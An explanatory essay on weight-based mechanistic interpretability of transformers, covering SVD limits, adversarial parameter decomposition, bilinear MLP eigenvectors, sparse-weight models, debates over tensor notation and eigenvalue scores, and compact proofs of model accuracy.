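No method could recover the three features from this matrix alone, because two perpendicular features of strength 1.5 give the same matrix, and so do four features of strength 0.75 spaced 45° apart. The input data can distinguish these descriptions. If each input contains exactly one of the three features, the three-term description needs about one term per input. A description using the two axes needs one term for $f_1$ and two for each of the others, an average of 1.67.

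*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods like the SVD can't find more directions in activations than the activations have dimensions. The rank of a weight matrix sets the same kind of limit. The most popular alternative is sparse dictionary learning, which trains a small network to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. However, it describes activations, not the weights that produce them, and it is hard to apply to features spread over several attention heads. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that the superposition hypothesis may be just a useful approximation.

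### Learning the parts of the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a large dictionary to the weights. Its method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one terms $u_c v_c^\top$, called subcomponents. As in the SVD, $v_c$ reads from the input and $u_c$ writes to the output. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank.

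The method learns the subcomponents by testing which ones the model can do without. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and save its predictions.
2. A helper network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays whole, and one with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full.
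4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from the saved predictions.

Some values of $r$ are random, and others come from a second optimizer that searches for the masks that do the most damage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had used only random masks. The later work found that, with random masks alone, removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents could make the predictions worse than random.

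The full training objective has five terms:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,L_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7 L_{\Delta} .$$

The first two terms are the KL divergences under the two kinds of mask. $L_{\text{importance}}$ penalizes high importance values, which favors explaining each prediction with few subcomponents. $L_\Delta$ penalizes any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

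$L_{\text{frequency}}$ discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. It penalizes each subcomponent in proportion to $s \log_2(1 + s)$, where $s$ is roughly the number of positions at which the subcomponent is important. This expression is $4 \log_2 5 \approx 9.3$ for one subcomponent that is important at four positions, but totals only $4 \log_2 3 \approx 6.3$ for two subcomponents that are each important at two positions. $L_{\text{importance}}$ would be the same in both cases.

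Allowing the masks to take any combination of values prevents the decomposition from becoming a lookup table, from which we would learn nothing about the model. Otherwise, the method could create a separate component for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark all the others as unimportant. Under VPD, the unimportant components can be switched back on at any time, and they would then spoil the predictions.

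The toy example shows why this demand can also be too strict. When only $f_1$ is present, the full matrix returns $1.5 f_1$. Removing the terms for both absent features returns $f_1$, which is shorter but points the same way. Removing only the term for $f_2$ turns the output by about 19°, even though $f_2$ was absent. Overlapping features always interfere a little, and an optimizer that can choose any masks can combine these small effects. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't aim for complete robustness, though they have no firm rule for how much is enough.

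### The QK matrix as a table of interactions

Once VPD has split $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the QK matrix splits too. For head $h$, let the query subcomponents be $a_c^h v_c^\top$ and the key subcomponents $b_d^h w_d^\top$. Multiplying out, and including the RoPE rotation for the distance between the two tokens, gives

$$W_{QK}^{h,\,(j-i)} = \sum_{c,d} \big(a_c^h \cdot R_{j-i}\, b_d^h\big)\; v_c\, w_d^\top .$$

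The bracket in this formula is a single number that measures how strongly a pair of subcomponents interacts. All the heads in a layer share the directions $v_c$ and $w_d$, and only this number depends on the head and the distance. So a direction can keep the same meaning at every distance, which was not true of the singular directions in ACC++. The drawback is that any query direction can interact with any key direction, whereas the SVD pairs each direction with only one other.

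Bushnaq and colleagues use the formula in two ways. Their static analysis compares the interaction numbers across heads and distances, after correcting for the lengths of the vectors. It needs one fact from the data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation, because the signs of its two vectors are arbitrary, as in the SVD. Their data-dependent analysis multiplies each number by the activations on a particular text:

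$$(x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(a_c^h \cdot R_{j-i}\, b_d^h\big)\,(w_d \cdot x_j).$$

Suppose "is" has a component of 2 along $v_c$, "it" has a component of 3 along $w_d$, and the interaction is 0.5 at a distance of one token and 0.1 at ten. This pair of subcomponents then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score when the words are adjacent and 0.6 when they are ten tokens apart. Summing over all pairs gives the head's score, apart from the contribution of any small part of the weights that the subcomponents don't capture.

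### What the decomposition found

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and each layer has six heads of size 128. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, about 205 were important at each position.

In the second layer, the query subcomponent with the largest weights was important at 96.7% of positions, and the key subcomponent with the largest weights at 99.8%. The two interacted strongly at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. So several heads partly share the previous-token attention that looks like the work of one head. The heads' OV matrices overlapped in what they read about as much as random matrices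 do, so the heads may be carrying different information from the same positions.

The same query subcomponent also interacted with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, mostly at longer distances. Another query subcomponent responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacted, mainly in two heads, with one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responded most strongly to "there". This would help the model recognize phrases like "it is" and "there is". But the match was crude, and a verb sometimes attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these two behaviors comes from watching the subcomponents on real text, so it is weaker than the evidence from the removal test.

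The subcomponent counts are mixed evidence for superposition. This layer used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, fewer than the 128 dimensions of a single head, so a single head's SVD would have had enough terms for them. It also used 226 value subcomponents, with weights spread across the heads, which is more than the 128 terms a single head's SVD can have. For attention patterns in this layer, VPD's advantage over the SVD would therefore have to come from allowing directions that aren't orthogonal and choosing them by their effects, rather than from finding more directions.

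### How faithful the parts are, and what they cost

If VPD has found the right parts, the model should still work when it runs on only the parts marked as important. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the loss of this reduced model with the original model's loss, and report how far through training the original model first reached the same loss as the reduced one.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
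|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The important subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's behavior, but they miss improvements that took most of the training to learn. Deliberately bad masks do far more damage. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks and 25 after 160 steps, whereas guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give at most 10.8. Some of this damage may be the harmless interference seen in the toy example, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

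They also compared VPD with transcoders, on the MLP layers only. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD lost less performance for a given number of active parts. This lead disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final predictions, as VPD is. The best transcoders then raised the loss by about 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders had learned to fit one test condition, and they raised the loss by about 3 when each one took the slightly wrong outputs of earlier transcoders as input. VPD's result barely changed. For attention, it would be more relevant to compare VPD with the singular directions of the same matrices, using the same helper network to decide which ones matter on each input.

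Repeated runs of VPD do not agree closely. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its nearest counterpart from a run with a different random start, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the separate read and write directions and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Before training, the figures were about 0.13 and 0.01. The runs share some structure, but a subcomponent found in one may not appear in the next. The SVD of a matrix with distinct singular values always gives the same rank-one terms, though they may not be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

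Editing the model is another way to test whether the parts are real. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one subcomponent's write direction so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They also chose this task because the model had subcomponents dedicated to it. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, training improved when the author restricted it to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This result is encouraging but anecdotal.

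The SVD of a matrix this size takes seconds. Training VPD took 400,000 steps, each on a batch of 64 texts of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens in total. That is a quarter of what the model itself was trained on, but the helper network has about 540 million parameters, based on its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the helper took about twice as much computation as training the model, before counting the repeated runs with masked weights. In an announcement carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results from a 67-million-parameter model are limited evidence for that, and the researchers expect larger models to need a larger helper.

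### MLP layers that eigenvectors can describe

The other response is to change the model. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) studies an MLP layer that uses multiplication in place of the nonlinear function that stops path expansion. Each neuron $a$ takes two dot products with the input and multiplies them, giving $(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$. Many current language models use a similar product, but they pass one factor through a nonlinear function first.

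To find out what makes the layer write in some output direction $u$, let $p_a$ be the vector that neuron $a$ writes. The output along $u$ is

$$\sum_a (u \cdot p_a)(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top \Big( \sum_a (u \cdot p_a)\, w_a v_a^\top \Big)\, x .$$

This is a bilinear form with the same vector $x$ on both sides, so only the symmetric part of its matrix matters:

$$Q = \tfrac12 \sum_a (u \cdot p_a)\,\big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big).$$

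A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$, so the output along $u$ is exactly

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k \cdot x)^2 .$$

A neuron that multiplies the two coordinates of its input is the simplest case. Here $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, and

$$w v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

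The eigenvalues of $wv^\top$ are both zero and therefore uninformative, but those of $Q$ are 0.5 and −0.5. The eigenvector for 0.5 responds to inputs whose coordinates have the same sign, and the eigenvector for −0.5 responds to inputs whose coordinates have opposite signs. The same identity gave every QK matrix its negative eigenvalues. In attention, the symmetric part described only a token's score with itself, but here it describes everything the layer does along $u$.

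The whole layer is the third-order tensor $\sum_a p_a \otimes w_a \otimes v_a$, an array with one index for the output and two for the input. Choosing an output direction $u$ reduces it to a matrix. If we don't know which output directions matter, we can flatten the two input indices into one and apply the SVD. Each term of the result pairs an output direction with a matrix like $Q$, which has its own eigenvectors.

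### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues tested this mostly on small image classifiers, where each class gives an output direction and the eigenvectors can be viewed as images. For handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The top two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its upper horizontal stroke in different places, and the next two detected the lower part. Negative eigenvectors mostly detected shapes that count against a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, far higher than for VPD's subcomponents, although the image classifiers and their task are much simpler.

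The pictures also showed overfitting. Without regularization, the eigenvectors focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

A harder test came from a public challenge to work out the rule behind an image classifier, which answered "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier work had needed several methods and some knowledge of the data. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, and its weights had one large positive eigenvalue whose eigenvector showed the target picture. One eigenvector is enough because the model squares the dot product of the image and the eigenvector, so a strong match and a strong opposite match both give a large positive number. This shows that the method can recover a known rule, but it doesn't solve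 the original challenge, because it can't be applied to the original network.

They also found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". They found it using input and output features from sparse dictionary learning, so the result does not come from the weights alone.

Eigenvectors only partly solve the problem of superposition. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, so a layer can have far more of them than it has dimensions, but the eigenvectors within each set are still at right angles. If an output depended on the squares of the three features in our toy example, $Q$ would again be 1.5 times the identity, and the eigenvectors would again be arbitrary.

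Pearce and colleagues found that, in language modelling, bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. The larger drawback is that developers have to train the model with bilinear layers from the start.

### Attention without a softmax

A bilinear MLP leaves the softmax in place. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes an attention layer that removes it. The layer computes two sets of attention scores and multiplies them entry by entry. Leaving aside position encoding, position $j$ then contributes

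$$(x_i^\top W_1\, x_j)\,(x_i^\top W_2\, x_j)\; W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the output at position $i$. The residual stream appears five times, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. The weight on one position no longer depends on the scores of the others, which removes the competition between tokens that complicated the skip-trigram account of one-layer models. According to the paper, transformers built from such layers perform comparably to standard ones on natural language.

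A deep model is still complicated even when its algebra is exact. Following this attention with a bilinear MLP doubles the polynomial's degree, to up to 10 per layer. Degrees multiply across layers, so twelve layers would give a degree of up to $10^{12}$. The resulting tensor would be too large to write out, so researchers have to keep it in factored form. Eigenvectors describe only one MLP layer at a time, just as a head's singular vectors describe only that head.

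*TensorLens* (2026) keeps the standard architecture and writes a whole transformer, including its MLPs and normalization, as a single tensor that maps all the input vectors to all the output vectors. Path expansion freezes the attention patterns, and *TensorLens* also freezes the other nonlinear steps, so the tensor, unlike the weights, changes with every input. In tests that perturbed the input, the tensor reflected the model's behavior better than standard ways of combining attention maps. It summarizes what the model did on one text, but it doesn't give us parts that we could look for in the weights. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds only three substantive works that apply tensor methods to interpretability, including *TensorLens* and the work on bilinear MLPs.

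### Training for sparse weights

Instead of looking for better directions, researchers can train a model so that its individual weights are easier to interpret. The architecture of an ordinary transformer doesn't favor any axes of the residual stream, so a single entry of $W_{OV}$ means little. Forcing most weights to be zero makes some axes special. For example, rotating the axes by 45° turns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

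The two matrices have the same eigenvalues and singular values, but only the first is sparse. Training a model to have few nonzero weights should therefore favor the first.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests whether sparsity makes single weights understandable across all the text a model was trained on. A language model writes a short description of when a given weight matters, and the researchers check the description on text that was not used to write it. By this standard, 17–35% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. A description that passes this check is more convincing than a label that merely sounds plausible, and the dense models provide the kind of baseline that many studies of singular vectors lack. At least 65% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still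 had no description that passed.

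## What the tools cost, and who thinks them worth it

Training a learned decomposition can take more computation than training the model it describes. The older tools take almost none, and the dispute over them is mainly about people's time. It began in October 2022, when Neel Nanda, who had analysed the toy models in the 2021 paper with Chris Olah, published a reading list for newcomers to interpretability. He told readers to skim or skip the paper's eigenvalues and tensor products, which he said had "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper" and weren't very important. He repeated the advice word for word in 2024, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*.

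### What Nanda told readers to study

Nanda wanted readers to focus on the residual stream, the QK and OV matrices, and the idea of tracing paths from input tokens to output logits. He also recommended studying skip-trigrams and their characteristic errors, and induction heads and why they need K-composition. Elhage and colleagues derived much of this with tensor products, but ordinary matrix notation is enough to follow it. Nanda therefore kept the decomposition of the model and dropped only the tensor-product notation and one summary statistic.

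Nanda labels this advice as personal opinion and gives no record of hours spent or findings gained. He is well placed to judge, since he did the analysis himself, but his 2024 list adds little to the 2022 one because it repeats the same sentence. He was also writing for people with limited time, and he told them to skip most of the rigour in the later paper on induction heads too. About a year and a half after the second list, he wrote that it badly needed an update and that his thoughts on interpretability had moved on, but he did not say whether this applied to eigenvalues.

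Nanda was not objecting to studying weights either. In the 2024 list he cites his own work on a network trained to do modular addition as an example of weight-based analysis, and calls it one of the most rigorous pieces of reverse engineering. His doubts are about MLP layers in superposition, where most neurons contribute to any given feature and each applies its own nonlinear function.

In the 2024 list, Nanda also cautions, crediting Buck Shlegeris, that the 2021 paper somewhat overstates how fully we can understand tiny attention-only transformers. This weakens one argument for learning the algebra. The expansion might be worth a lot of effort if it gave a complete understanding of even a small model, but Shlegeris's four-string example showed that an exact formula can still leave a reader with the wrong picture of what a head does.

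### The case for the notation and the score

Elhage and colleagues call tensors the natural language for what a head does, because a head takes a table with one row per position and returns another table of the same shape. A matrix maps a vector to a vector, so a map from tables to tables needs two input indices and two output indices. This is correct as a description of the mathematical object, but a newcomer may still find it easier to multiply a table by one matrix on each side than to use tensor notation.

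*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* argues for using eigenvalues because the expanded matrices are so large. Writing out a one-layer model as QK and OV circuits leaves no algorithmic mystery, it argues, but we then understand the model only as we might understand a giant linear regression or a large database, so we still need a summary. It calls the eigenvalue score imperfect but "quite strong evidence of copying", because mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely by chance, and expresses the hope that someone will find a better decomposition. It also warns that understanding a network through summary statistics alone is very limiting, and recommends interactive visualisations.

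In *graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, the blog version of the paper on drawings, Taylor argues that deep learning consists almost entirely of operations on tensors, so interpretability researchers should be able to understand these operations easily. But Taylor says people often get confused about which operation is happening and lose sight of the overall structure. The drawings are meant to fix this, so the argument supports learning about tensors more than using the ⊗ symbol.

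Two blog posts also discuss the 2021 paper. *Transformer Circuits* describes the eigenvalue analysis as an interesting but imperfect way to see which groups of tokens reinforce each other. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) names residual streams, QK and OV circuits, and path expansions as the foundation for later work, which is nearly the same list that Nanda recommended. Two posts are a very small sample, and neither reports using eigenvalues to find something new.

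The induction head is the best argument for the effort spent on toy models. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said that he and his colleagues had found this circuit in two-layer attention-only models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Eigenvalues were only partly responsible for this success, because researchers used them to confirm the mechanism and not to discover the heads.

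Olah's summary of follow-up research, added to the 2021 paper in February 2023, gives a rough idea of what other researchers took up. It covers superposition, MLP neurons, the composition of heads, induction heads and, in one entry, the SVD of weights. It has no entry on the eigenvalue score.

### The cost of learning

A reader who had forgotten almost everything about tensor products got stuck on the paper's tensor formula and, within days of publication, posted a short explanation to fill in the steps the paper left out. The explanation defined the tensor product of two spaces as the set of all products $v \otimes w$, where $v \otimes w$ is the table with entries $v_i w_j$. A commenter corrected this definition, pointing out that most elements of the space are sums of several such products.

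The difference matters for attention. In the two-token example that we worked through earlier, the token vectors were $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, so the residual stream was the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every table of the form $v \otimes w$ has rank 1, because its rows are all multiples of $w$. This table has rank 2, so under the first definition the head's input would not belong to the space the head acts on. The author replaced the definition, and the derivation still worked because the maps are linear and therefore apply to each product in a sum separately.

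Another possible source of error is the rule at the end of the post, that any matrix product $ABC$ can be rewritten as $(A \otimes C)$ acting on $B$. In the convention of the 2021 paper, that should be $A \otimes C^\top$. With the OV matrix from the same example and each token attending only to itself, the correct outputs are $(12, 4)$ and $(24, 8)$, but omitting the transpose gives $(12, 24)$ and $(4, 8)$. A footnote explains that the matrix multiplies from the right, but someone who remembers only the rule could easily omit the transpose.

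This is one person's experience, and it can be read as evidence for or against the notation, which confused a motivated reader but became clear after a page of explanation. The notation is harder to follow for the attention scores of a second-layer head, where each term needs six indices.

Nanda also recorded a three-hour reading of the paper, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which he promises to point out which parts are underappreciated and which are "a bit of a waste of time". The length gives some idea of how much there is to explain, but the recording covers the whole paper and includes his own opinions, so we can't use it to estimate how much effort the tensors or eigenvalues take to understand.

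### The cost of computing

Analyzing a single head takes little computing time. Elhage and colleagues advise keeping the large matrices in factored form, which can turn a very slow calculation on a GPU into an instantaneous one on a CPU. The time needed to find eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's width, so replacing a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix with a 64 × 64 one makes that step almost 500 million times faster.

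Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes an estimated 70 billion arithmetic operations. Computing the product $W_E W_U$, which is the same for every head, takes about 59 billion of these. Each head then needs about 80 million more to form its 64 × 64 matrix and find the eigenvalues. By comparison, running the model once on a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 250 billion operations.

Methods based on activations can be cheap too. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two similar prompts, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". They copy one component's activation from the first run into the second and see whether the answer changes. Testing each head and MLP of GPT-2 small separately takes 156 patched runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda describes in the 2024 list, approximates all of these effects at once:

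$$\text{effect} \approx (a_1 - a_2) \cdot g_2 ,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the component's activations on the two prompts and $g_2$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation on the second. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

For single heads, the disagreement is about human time. Computing a head's eigenvalues takes a fraction of a second, but someone then has to find out what the head does, just as Millidge and Black had to spend hours labelling singular directions by hand. The amount of computation matters only for the learned decompositions.

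### The cost of being misled

Some of the errors described earlier came from the tools themselves, such as the faulty composition scores and the matrices that have only positive eigenvalues but don't copy. Catching such errors takes more knowledge of linear algebra than computing the scores does, so a researcher who uses the software without learning the theory risks missing them.

The alternatives to analysing weights also have problems, which weakens this argument against it. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so small changes to the score barely affect the attention. A gradient-based method will then underestimate the influence of the token whose match caused the head to attend there.

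In our earlier "Harry Potter" example, a gradient estimate gives only about a sixth of the match's true effect. The match added 5 to the score of "Potter", which received 97.4% of the attention among five positions. Without the match, each position would have received 20%, so the match added 77 percentage points. The slope of the attention with respect to the score is only $0.974 \times 0.026 \approx 0.025$, so a gradient estimate predicts that removing the match would lower the attention on "Potter" by $5 \times 0.025$, or about 13 points. The product of the two heads' weight matrices shows the match directly. Rerunning the model without the match would also give the correct drop, and Nanda notes that later versions of attribution patching handle saturated attention better.

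Removing a component can also mislead. According to Nanda's list, later components sometimes change their behaviour to compensate, which makes the missing one appear less important than it was. Rescaling by the final layer normalisation accounts for up to 30% of this compensation in extreme cases.

Nanda describes a subtler illusion that can occur when researchers use training to find a direction to patch. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on some feature but does not affect the output, while the second coordinate affects the output but is always 0. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ from an input with activation $(1, 0)$ to one with $(-1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$, which changes the output. A researcher could conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent the feature, although the feature has no influence on the output and the patch only switched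 on a coordinate that the model never uses. Inspecting the weights would show that the first coordinate does not affect the output.

The two kinds of method produce different errors, so checking one against the other is often worth the time. Eigenvalues are useful as one quick check among several, provided the researcher already knows how to interpret them.

### What primers and courses kept

Nanda's advice can be compared with what teachers chose to include. Ferrando and colleagues introduce the QK and OV matrices, the direct path, virtual heads and the composition score entirely in ordinary matrix notation. For two layers with one head each, they write

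$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_{OV}^1 W_U + xW_{OV}^2 W_U + xW_{OV}^1 W_{OV}^2 W_U .$$

This is easier to read than the tensor version, partly because it leaves out the attention patterns. But keeping them doesn't require tensor products. If $X$ is the table of token vectors, the last term becomes $A^2 A^1 X W_{OV}^1 W_{OV}^2 W_U$. The primer mentions the eigenvalue score only later, as one way of identifying copying heads.

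Ordinary notation also takes effort to learn. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn in *Formulation* that mathematicians may find the primer confusing because it writes vectors as rows. These course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, cover the primer, the 2021 paper and the work of Dar and colleagues on translating weights into the vocabulary. They keep the tensor product, including its definition as a block matrix, the derivation for one head and the rule for combining two heads in sequence, but don't mention eigenvalues. At the end, Loftus and colleagues ask students whether they prefer the intuition of the 2021 paper or the concreteness of the primer, so they did not consider the choice of style settled.

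Both teaching texts kept the QK and OV matrices. They differed on tensor products, and neither made the eigenvalue score central. This fits Nanda's ranking, but two teaching texts show only what their writers thought worth explaining to beginners, and either group of writers may have read his list.

### What understanding saves in a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much understanding a model shortens a proof about its accuracy, which is easier to compare than opinions about insight. They trained 151 small models to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head, no MLP, and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

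The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of the attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The SVD of the expanded QK matrix confirmed this. Its largest singular value was about 620 times the second, and the corresponding query direction had nearly the same value for every number, so the head's preference for large numbers hardly depended on the number at the last position. Gross and colleagues checked the copying directly on the diagonal of the OV circuit. Eigenvalues would not have been enough for a proof, because they don't limit what the matrix does to any particular token.

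In each proof, a program computes a number from a model's weights, and a general argument shows that, for any model with this architecture, the number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Wherever the researchers couldn't explain part of the model, they had to assume that it did whatever would cause the most errors.

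The longest proof consists of running the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. A much shorter one uses the split into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path. If the model is right whenever the smaller numbers in the input are all the same, it is also right when they differ, because the head's output is a weighted average. This leaves fewer than a million cases to check. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the attended number, and some also replace the QK circuit with a low-rank approximation.

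| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for large numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the QK circuit at low rank | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with the SVD alone | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |

Separating the paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five points. Using the more detailed understanding made it only another 16 times shorter and lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The low-rank approximation saved no computation at this size, since the program still had to multiply out the OV circuit, which the researchers couldn't compress. So in this model the path decomposition, which Nanda recommended, was far more useful than the SVD.

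The last row shows why singular values alone give weak guarantees. The largest singular value limits how much a matrix can lengthen a vector, but attention depends only on the differences between scores in the same row. For a 64 × 64 matrix whose entries are all 5, the largest singular value is 320, which guarantees only that these differences are at most $320\sqrt2 \approx 453$, when in fact they are all zero. Gross and colleagues got better results by bounding the differences directly.

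They also needed to avoid adding up worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of the model contributes $y$ to the correct answer's lead and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is 0 or 10. The total is always zero, but adding the worst case of each part gives $0 - 10 = -10$. If we know that the second part depends mainly on $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into the first part before taking the minimum, which gives the correct total of zero. Without this trick, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9%.

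Researchers can also use the proofs to grade an explanation. Proofs that treated the QK circuit as having rank 1 gave tighter guarantees for models whose QK circuit was closer to rank 1. For one group of proofs, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross presents this as an agenda for benchmarking interpretability, in which a good explanation should help us prove something we care about.

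Proof is a strict measure of insight, however, because small unexplained errors may mostly cancel in the running model, but a proof must allow for them all adding up. If 1,024 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, while the worst case is about 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor of the QK circuit separately, the guaranteed limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. A rough understanding that is good enough to predict what a head will do can therefore count for nothing under this measure.

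Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing a related idea. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as verifying that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. The compact proofs cover a one-layer model on the toy task of finding the largest number. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights; they had worked out how the model did the task before they wrote them.
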